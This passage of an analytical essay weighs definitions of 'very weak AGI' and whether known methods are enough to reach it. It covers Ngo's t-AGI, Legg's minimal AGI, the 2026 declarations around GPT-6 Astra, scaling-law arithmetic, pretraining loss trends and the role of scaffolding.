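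Chollet's organisation now says that invention is the main thing missing. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and is supposed to measure the "invention gap", which Faisal describes as the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The organisers made this distinction in a year when Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. They count such results as exhaustive work on problems that someone has already formalised.

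The foundation acknowledges that its target moves. It wants to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so it needs a new test whenever systems catch up on the old one. This is a sensible way to direct research, but it means that no ARC-AGI score will ever be enough to show that AGI has arrived. Invention is also much too high a bar for weak AGI, because most people never have an idea that is new to the world, yet nobody doubts that they can learn an unfamiliar game.

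## What "very weak AGI" would have to mean

Requiring invention is too strict a test for weak AGI, but a definition can just as easily be so loose that it includes any program that accepts text input. The lowest useful category lies between these, and a proposal for it should meet five conditions.

The definition has to exclude a router over narrow programs, meaning a switch that sends chess positions to a chess engine, sums to a calculator and French to a translator. However many programs it has, such a system fails on any request its builders did not foresee, and on any request that needs two of its programs at once, such as explaining a chess move in French to a child. A system that contains a router can still qualify if the programs behind it are general enough. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a faster and a slower model, but each model could handle almost any text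 on its own.

The category also has to include systems that perform far below a skilled adult, as long as their performance is fairly even across kinds of task. In one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), an agent's capability is how difficult a task it can manage on average, and the agent is fully general if it can do every kind of task up to an equivalent difficulty. By this standard, a system that can do only the easiest tasks of every kind is general, but one that solves the same number of tasks by mastering a few kinds is not.

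Someone other than the claimant should choose the tasks, preferably after the system is finished. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likens a definition of AGI written by a company that profits from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard is suspect even if its technical content is sound. The paper also points out that "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort. So a proposal also has to state the budget and the permitted help, such as web search, other programs, or a person who corrects mistakes.

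Finally, the label has to predict something that single benchmarks do not. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people mostly use terms like AGI to predict a change of phase or that AI is nowhere near its ceiling (Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*). Calling a system "very weak AGI" could support only a more modest prediction, that it will do passably on an ordinary task nobody has tried it on. Benchmark scores already correlate with one another, so the label adds something only if it also rules out large gaps between the abilities that benchmarks cover.

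Three candidates for such a category have already come up: the "Emerging" level, the four Metaculus tests, and a rule that a system must score above zero on each of the ten human abilities. Two more come from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI at the time, and Shane Legg.

### Measuring by length of task

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) replaces the single threshold with one for each length of task. To be a *t*-AGI, a system has to outdo most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. One-second tasks include answering trivia questions, recognising an object in a picture, and knowing what happens when someone pushes a string. One-minute tasks include answering questions about a short video and blurring part of a photo in Photoshop. One-hour tasks include taking exams, writing short articles, making medical diagnoses and learning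 the rules of a new game, and one-month tasks include founding a startup and writing an operating system. A one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

The time limit applies only to the people, not the system, because Ngo expects that a system able to do a task at all will usually do it cheaply. Ngo judged the systems of spring 2023 to be one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from one-hour AGIs. In the discussion under the post, he guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every year and a half, which implies about 100 seconds in 2026. Another commenter expected the growth to speed up and predicted 2,000 seconds, or roughly half an hour, for 2026. Few other definitions of AGI allow numerical forecasts that can later be checked and compared.

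One commenter objected that the time a task takes a person is the wrong measure. The commenter had spent a month or two designing an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and had developed concepts along the way that made it possible to say at once how a weaker laser would affect the design. Summarising a 10,000-page book also takes a person a month, but the commenter expected language models to manage that soon, and thought original lidar research would need new algorithms. Ngo replied that such research is simply a one-month task, and that tasks of the same length would become possible closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

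Astra's results suggest that task length is at best a rough guide to what a system can do. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose research-level problems can take specialists weeks, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. The word "most" in Ngo's definition allows for some of this unevenness, but a system could be a one-month AGI in mathematics and fall far short of that level when using ordinary software.

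Comparing AI with experts causes a different problem on short tasks. The same commenter noted that a chess grandmaster who glances at a board for one second draws on years of practice and could easily beat GPT-4. Ngo chose experts because laypeople have barely tried most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess means little. For a very weak category, it would be better to compare AI with ordinary adults, and only on tasks they can do.

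### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg makes that restriction in a post that Marcus quotes in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*. He requires a system to outdo the typical person at nearly every kind of mental work that people can ordinarily do. He has since called this level "minimal AGI". "Full AGI" would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a summary of his public statements, describes the minimal level as the point where a system no longer fails in ways that would be surprising in a person.

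Legg has long distrusted fixed tests of AGI. In an interview reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models*, he says that performance is much easier to measure when you have a specific thing in mind, but AGI is by definition not about a specific thing. He proposes a two-stage test, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. The system must first pass the whole range of typical human tasks. Teams with access to every detail of the system then search for weak points for months and must find none.

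The search is far harder to pass than the list of tasks. If a system passes all of 300 randomly chosen tasks, its examiners can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such tasks. But with 10,000 kinds of everyday task, it could still have nearly 100 weak points, and teams searching for months would probably find some. People would also fail such a search, since everyone falls for optical illusions and makes mistakes about probability. Legg avoids that problem by counting only failures that would be surprising in a person, but the examiners must then judge what is surprising.

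Shane Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Marcus accuses him of moving the goalposts, because the two had earlier discussed a more demanding standard. Marcus may be right, but minimal AGI is still the most demanding of the five candidates here.

### Five definitions, six cases

The table applies each candidate definition to the same six cases. Two of the cases are people, because a definition of weak general intelligence should give a sensible result for people whose intelligence is general but limited. Many of the verdicts are estimates, because nobody has run most of the tests on most of the cases.

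| Case | "Emerging" level | Metaculus tests | No zero in ten abilities | *t*-AGI: longest *t* | Minimal AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Arguable | No | No | About a second, text only | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Yes | No | No | Nearly a minute | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes | Not demonstrated | No published scores | Over a minute, perhaps an hour | Not demonstrated |
| Six-year-old child | Depends on who counts as "unskilled" | No | Probably | None | No |
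| Adult who cannot form new memories | Yes | Probably not | No | Unclear, as for any adult | No |
| Router over narrow programs | Depends on the task list | No | Possibly | None | No |

A six-year-old is a clear example of broad, low-level competence. She can follow a story, learn a card game, argue with her parents and remember a promise. Yet she probably satisfies only the rule against zeros, and even that assumes credit for simple counting and a few written words. She would fail the Metaculus tests because she has not learned algebra, and she does not meet Ngo's definition because she cannot beat experts at anything. She could be the "unskilled human" of Morris and colleagues, if children count. Standards like these partly measure what people learn at school, and a model trained on much of the web has been exposed to a great deal of that material.

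The adult in the table resembles Henry Molaison. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of each of his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation, solve crosswords and score above average on intelligence tests, but he forgot new events within minutes. He would score zero for storing memories, so under the rule against zeros he would not count as generally intelligent. He might also fail the Metaculus Turing test, because a judge who returned to a remark from 20 minutes earlier could take him for the machine. On one-minute tasks his condition would hardly matter. His longest *t* is unclear, but only because it is unclear for everyone. An ordinary person with a library and a free week could outdo many experts who have one minute, but not all.

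The rule against zeros is also the easiest for a router to satisfy. A router could combine one small program for each ability, such as a speech recogniser for hearing, a database for memory and a solver for one family of puzzles, and score a few points on every ability. The rule therefore needs a separate requirement that the system be unified, like the one in the Metaculus question. Legg's procedure doesn't need this requirement, because its search for weak points would quickly expose a router.

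### The case that AGI arrived years ago

If the bar for weak AGI is low enough, GPT-4 or an earlier model has already passed it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this argument about ChatGPT and its competitors in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared these models with ENIAC, the 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, so it could take on problems that its predecessors could not. Later computers were faster and more reliable, but historians still count ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

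Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that the models were already general in topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, such as text and images. But they put most weight on a user's ability to set a new task just by describing it or giving a few examples. For instance, they made up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and asked for some. An older system could do only what its engineers had planned and collected data for, even if that was many things. A model that takes instructions can attempt anything a user can describe, which a router cannot do.

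Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also divide criticisms into two kinds. Some critics say AGI must be built a certain way, with explicit symbols or with consciousness. Others predict that systems built the way they are now will fail some test. The two writers reject the first kind of criticism because they think a good test should be enough, and that people should improve a bad one. They find the second kind useful, but expect later models to prove many of the predictions wrong.

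Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that this lowered the bar, and reported that Legg agreed. Their strongest objection was to the essay's claim that models perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in language and that has a measurable result. This was false in 2023, when models invented facts in biographies, broke the rules of chess and could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers. Marcus and Davis added that nobody calls graphics chips or the web AGI, though both also turned out to have uses their designers never planned.

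The comparison with graphics chips is weak, because someone has to write a program for each new use of a chip, whereas a model takes the task in ordinary words. Marcus and Davis also argue that if language models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything. That doesn't follow, since people have general intelligence and still use calculators. The multiplication example is a more serious objection. A weak AGI may be poor at hard problems, but a nine-year-old can do this one, so the system failed at a level it was supposed to cover. Several such failures in 2023 made it doubtful whether GPT-4 had general ability at a low level or was only good at some scattered tasks.

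Matuschak claimed less with the phrase "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". He conceded limits in depth, speed and memory, and claimed only breadth on short tasks. This is close to a *t*-AGI with a lower human standard, and the evidence from 2023 mostly supported it. He was also fairly confident that a specially trained GPT-4 could pass three of the four Metaculus tests at once, though he could not see how to make it fast enough for the Atari game.

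In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made the stronger claim in Nature that language models already have human-level general intelligence. An article by Erika Johnson for the university explains their reasoning. Chen and colleagues first remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection, mastery of every field, or superhuman ability. They also don't require a body, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent, or an absence of errors, since people have false memories. They then consider three tiers of the kinds of evidence that people accept from one another: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert performance, including olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. They find that leading models meet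 the lower two, and conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do the models.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that this mistakes good test results for flexibility. Their most useful evidence is a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. But the study found this difference by observing behaviour, so it is better support for harder tests than for abandoning them. They also played down AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of existing techniques. That has been less convincing since September, when OpenAI announced a proof for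 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) criticize the tiers themselves in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, which they later revised to answer Chen and colleagues. The tiers are only as good as the tests in them, and a test score reflects both the system's capacity to work something out and whether it met the material in training. Chen and colleagues also need success on the higher tier to imply the ordinary abilities beneath it. This holds for people, because anyone who wins an olympiad medal can also remember a conversation from the day before, but a model can win the medal without having that ability.

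The low version of the claim is therefore sound. By 2023 a single system could attempt almost any short language task and often do it acceptably, which no earlier machine could do. Toner agrees that ChatGPT was general in a meaningful way, and concludes that "AGI" stopped being a useful term in 2022. The human-level version needs evidence about ordinary abilities, which olympiad scores do not provide.

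### September 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September produced the most prominent declarations of AGI so far. At a briefing for reporters, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back might date AGI to about this time, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

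OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He had made the same announcement before, according to the headline of TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Nvidia had a commercial interest, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its chips.

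AGI Society notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. A vague threshold is good enough for comparing AGI with superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* treats intelligence as a continuum and argues that the two need no exact boundaries because they are so far apart. But a vague threshold does not help anyone decide which of three successive models was the first AGI.

Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected some of the replies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". One such failure could disqualify Astra under Legg's definition, but a very weak category would tolerate one, so the number of failures matters more. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked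 which humans Astra was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

To supply the missing standard, AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, a test by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should be able to do ordinary people's jobs. One of the newest, by Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets ten very different tasks and treats success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The comparison relies on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had tried Astra on several of the abilities that the other tests require.

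The comparison also contains a real example of why a system has to be unified. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof within days of the declarations, but an unreleased model stronger than Astra found the proof. Astra only formalised and checked it. AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to Astra. A company that is allowed to count everything any of its models has done is in the same position as the builder of a router.

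### What the choice does to the engineering claim

Under the "Emerging" level, or for tasks of about a minute, the engineering claim is already true, because developers built the systems that qualify by training on text, adding reinforcement learning and writing scaffolds. Current systems would probably pass the Metaculus tests if someone ran them. Whether they satisfy the rule against zeros depends on whether notes that a scaffold saves count as memory. Brockman calls it a detail whether memories are stored in a model's weights or on a "scratchpad", and anyone who agrees will expect engineers to remove the last zero soon, if they haven't already.

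If "very weak AGI" means minimal AGI, the claim remains open. According to Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, Legg thinks reliable AGI will take algorithmic changes and better ways of collecting data as well as larger models. Whether those changes would be new ideas depends on which methods are already known.

Ngo's measure is the most informative because it gives a length of time, while the others mostly give a yes or a no. For this purpose, ordinary adults should replace the experts, someone independent should draw the tasks from those that ordinary adults can do, and the result should state the help given and the cost. "Very weak AGI" could then mean passing at one hour. An hour, unlike a minute, gives an examiner time to teach the system something unfamiliar and see whether it can use it. GPT-4 would probably fail at that length, and Astra may well pass. Molaison would pass if he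 could keep a notebook, which is the same help that a scaffold gives a model.

The main difficulty is testing. Suppose examiners use 300 tasks and time ten people on each. This takes 50 hours of human work if each task lasts a minute, and 3,000 hours if each lasts an hour. If each lasts a month, it takes 250 years of full-time work, so nobody will measure long tasks properly. The one-hour version also leaves out whatever a person builds up over weeks, as the lidar designer did. A system could pass it without retaining anything from one day to the next.

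## The argument that engineering is enough

People who think weak AGI is an engineering problem seldom set out their reasoning in full, but their interviews and essays together supply an argument with four premises:

1. Language models already learn in a general way. One training procedure produces skill at law, cooking and programming, and nobody has to design a new procedure for each subject.
2. More computing, more data and more reinforcement learning bring dependable gains.
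3. Engineers can fill the gaps that training leaves with components they already know how to build, such as search tools, saved notes and programs that check answers.
4. No gap that matters for weak AGI needs anything beyond this training and these components.

The first three premises say that known methods work well. Only the fourth says that they are enough.

Two groups argue that engineering is enough, but they disagree about where progress will come from. Leaders at OpenAI mostly expect further training to supply the missing abilities. A looser group of engineers and researchers expects more from the system built around the model, and some of them think that making models bigger will bring little further improvement.

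### Trusting the model

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". He meant AGI as traditionally understood, and TIME pointed readers to OpenAI's demanding definition of it. Anyone who can build AGI in that sense can also build weak AGI. But Altman did not describe the method, so outsiders could not check his claim.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's head of research until 2024, made a more specific prediction in June 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he said that people looking back from 2035 would see only three fundamental ideas: language models built on Transformers, scaling up their pretraining (the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text), and reasoning. He thought refining these ideas would be extremely hard but expected no new fundamental ones, though he said he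 kind of hoped he was wrong.

As evidence, McGrew says that after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the roadmap was fairly obvious inside the company: more pretraining, then images, and eventually a model that could operate a computer. All of this arrived within five years, and a plan that holds up that long is a good sign of an engineering problem. But McGrew was describing the plan afterwards, when it is easy to remember the parts that worked. He also says OpenAI only really began to develop reasoning in 2021, so work on one of his three fundamental ideas was barely under way when the roadmap already seemed obvious.

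Greg Brockman made the boldest statement in April 2026. Asked how far text models could go, he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, "it is going to go to AGI". He was explaining why OpenAI had just shut down its video generator to save computing power for its main models. He conceded that the company might miss something by concentrating on one kind of model, and said the plan included "further science and research" as well as engineering. He also said that progress now depended on the harness as well as the model, so he belongs partly to both groups.

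In August, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that the company had covered "80%" of the path to AGI, according to 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*, a Chinese business report based on a TIME article. Estimating a percentage requires assuming that the whole path is known, so Chen's figure cannot be evidence that nothing unknown remains. The last 20% may also take longer than the rest, as it did for self-driving cars.

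All these speakers have commercial interests. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, noted that Altman's claim suited a company that needed ever more money and computing. By the time of Chen's estimate, OpenAI's finance chief had told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Sequoia, the venture capital firm that hosted McGrew, has invested in OpenAI. The claims could still be true, and people inside the company have seen results that outsiders have not, but OpenAI's published measurements are better evidence than its leaders' confidence.

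### Why predicting text might teach general skills

The case for the first premise starts from what training rewards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A model that predicts better can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file.

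To make the file very small, the model has to capture regularities in the subject as well as in the spelling. The same procedure rewards this for every subject at once, so it is reasonable to expect the model to learn broadly. McGrew reports something similar for reasoning, where work on mathematics also made models better at legal questions.

But the gains do not spread everywhere. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but that one of its four measures showed no change. That measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch tentatively suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. One benchmark is thin evidence, but a weak AGI has to cope with tasks that nobody trained it for, so the first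 premise would be doubtful if many other tests outside the developers' focus showed the same thing.

### What scaling buys

The second premise has the best quantitative support. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan, found that a model's loss, which is its average penalty on text it has not seen, falls smoothly as the computing, data and number of weights increase. CoRecursive, a software podcast, discusses the result under the heading "Why Throwing GPUs at It Just Worked". In 2022 a team at DeepMind fitted a formula that is easy to work with:

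*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, so ten times the computing is enough to increase both weights and tokens to about 3.2 times as many.

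| Computing | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 15.5% |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 16.9% |

Each row uses ten times as much computing as the one above it and improves the loss by about 30% less. The gains are dependable but shrinking, which is why McGrew says that every further step in intelligence takes an exponential increase in computing. The formula is very useful for planning, because a company can fit the curve to small models and then estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

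The floor is much less certain than the curve. A 2024 reanalysis of DeepMind's data put the floor at about 1.82 instead of 1.69. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss to set limits on AI development.

A more serious difficulty is that the formula predicts loss, whereas people want to know what a model will be able to do. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. But the curve does not show which abilities those will be, or whether they will include running a small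 shop. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's capability index rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as they did for the best open models overall. Ivanov is not sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies' private models.

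Reinforcement learning also seems to have worked for more than one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that progress on the same index roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. It suggests that both jumps came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, but if this is right, a second company got about the same speedup from a published kind of method, which strongly supports the second premise, at least on the tasks the index covers.

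### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

The formula suggests that the loss should fall more and more slowly if computing grows at a steady rate, but in 2026 it began to fall faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken nearly seven years to fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, compared with one year at the later rate.

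This has a more ordinary explanation than a new idea. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Then in the spring of 2026 OpenAI finished a new base model, code-named Spud. Brockman told Kantrowitz that it brought together "maybe two years worth of research".

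gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines these facts. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problems, added two years of ordinary improvements all at once, and then used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another big training run. gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it.

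Research on earlier years also suggests that progress came from many small improvements. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took one public recipe for building models and one public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Most of the data improvements came from collecting more web pages, extracting the text properly and filtering out the bad parts. This work is hard and valuable, but few people would call it a conceptual breakthrough.

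However, Patel and Han's largest models used about 1/60,000 as much computing as Chinchilla, and some improvements matter only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. It might multiply the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. Patel and Han's experiment could therefore understate how much new designs contribute to the biggest models.

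The acceleration might also be partly an illusion. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected the published figures for this, though a change in 2024 would not explain a break in 2026.

The fall in loss probably came mostly from engineering, though OpenAI has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to be sure. Even if one new idea had made training three times as efficient, a company without it could have reached the same loss by spending three times as much, so the idea would not have been necessary. The engineering claim fails only if known methods can't reach the target within the budget. Others credit AI coding tools with speeding up the research, but the work would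 still be engineering if AI did part of it.

### Trusting the system around the model

While OpenAI's leaders were praising scale, others argued that the gains from it were running out. In August 2025, Vinci Rufus wrote in *AGI Requires Systems Engineering, Not Just Model Scaling* that "AGI is an engineering problem, not a model training problem." Rufus thought that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini showed diminishing returns from scaling, and that AGI would come from combining models with memory, well-chosen context and deterministic workflows, which are fixed sequences of steps that ordinary software runs the same way every time. The combined system would be able to do things that none of its parts could.

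Rufus was right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled when he wrote, but his claim was a poor forecast because the loss started falling quickly about six months later. He could still be right that systems matter, even if he was wrong about models.

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who moved into AI safety, had made a more careful version of the case in 2023. He called a language model with added memory, planning and tools a "language model cognitive architecture", because the parts correspond loosely to systems in the human brain. Herd argued that the parts could improve one another. For example, a system that remembers which plans failed can plan better, and better plans give it more useful things to remember. Progress could therefore be faster than improvements in any single part would suggest, and the language model might not need to grow much. Herd admitted that nobody knew how far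 this approach would go. At the time, one of its best successes was a program that played Minecraft, which he considered fairly limited.

The cleanest evidence for this version comes from experiments that keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. In 2024 researchers at Princeton gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real faults from open-source programs. When the model saw some relevant files and had to write a repair in one attempt, it fixed 2.7% of them. When it could repeatedly run commands on an ordinary command line and read the results, it fixed 11%. With commands that the researchers had designed for language models, it fixed 18%. These commands showed a file about 100 lines at a time, kept search results short and rejected edits that would have broken the program's syntax. The same model fixed nearly seven times as many faults with these commands as it did in one attempt. The later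 gains on ARC-AGI-3 from keeping a model's reasoning between moves were similar in kind.

Better models then made much of that careful design unnecessary. In 2025 the same group released an agent of about 100 lines of code, with a command line as its only tool. Using Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65% of a different selection of the same kind of fault. The percentages are not exactly comparable, but the difference is too large for the choice of faults to explain. Giving a weak model a loop and a way to act improved it enormously, but most of the improvement after that came from better models.

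### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later levels off. Eventually a more general method that makes better use of growing computing power wins. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs with more human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Much the same happened in Go and computer vision. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

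This is an awkward conclusion for anyone who wants to build AGI out of workflows. A workflow contains its designer's idea of how to do a job, just as an old chess program contained its designer's idea of a good position. The next model may do the job better without the workflow. McGrew gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which could not use tools. A developer who wanted it to search the web would have had to write software to manage that. About six months later, o3 had learned through training to use tools while reasoning, which replaced part of that software.

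Defenders of the systems version can reasonably reply that Sutton was criticising built-in knowledge of particular subjects. A file for notes, a web browser and a command line contain no theory of tax or chemistry, and they become more useful as models improve. The Go program AlphaGo, one of the best examples of the bitter lesson, also used a search procedure that people wrote. Developers can train a model inside its scaffold, so that it learns to use the notes and the browser. Brockman describes OpenAI's work similarly, as building the model and the product together.

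The reply works well for general tools but poorly for fixed workflows. A company that writes 500 workflows for 500 office tasks has built something close to the router over narrow programs. It will need another workflow when a new task arrives, so the system could be very profitable without being a weak AGI. But the bitter lesson is about which approach wins over decades, while the engineering claim is only about whether people can build a certain system now, and a scaffold that becomes obsolete in two years can still pass a test today.

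The bitter lesson therefore weakens one version of the engineering argument, but not the argument as a whole. If Sutton is right that learning beats design, the obvious response is to spend more on learning, which is what OpenAI does. But Sutton does not think language models are the right kind of learner. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to replace them. So someone can fully accept the bitter lesson and still think a new idea is needed.

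### What the fourth premise has to bear

Most of the evidence so far is about the first three premises. Training produces broad skills, spending more lowers the loss, and simple tools multiply what a model can accomplish. A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. If weak AGI needs 50 abilities and known methods can deliver only 49, the project will fail even though the first three premises may all be true in any ordinary sense.

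The best argument for the fourth premise is that people have often called a gap fundamental shortly before ordinary methods closed it. People said that language models could not resolve ambiguous pronouns, then that they could not do hard mathematics, then that they could not learn games without instructions. After enough such cases, it is reasonable to expect the next gap to close too. But developers close the easiest gaps first, so the remaining ones are probably harder than those already closed. The record is a good reason to expect many more gaps to close, but it does not show that all of them will.

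How strong the premise must be also depends on the standard. A standard based on ordinary one-hour tasks requires a much weaker premise than Legg's minimal AGI, which includes whatever a typical person learns over months in a job. Altman, Brockman and Chen were all talking about something at least as demanding as Legg's standard. Their critics often attack the strongest form of the premise, while their supporters defend the weakest.

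Several observations would count heavily against the premise. Outsiders could test systems on 300 one-hour tasks that ordinary adults can do, replacing the tasks regularly so that nobody can train for them. If developers then raised their spending tenfold and the loss kept falling, but for two years the best systems stayed at around 80% and every company's system failed at the same kinds of task with every scaffold anyone tried, that would be strong evidence that something is missing. The most direct refutation would be a system that finally passed, but only by using a method nobody had described by December 2026.

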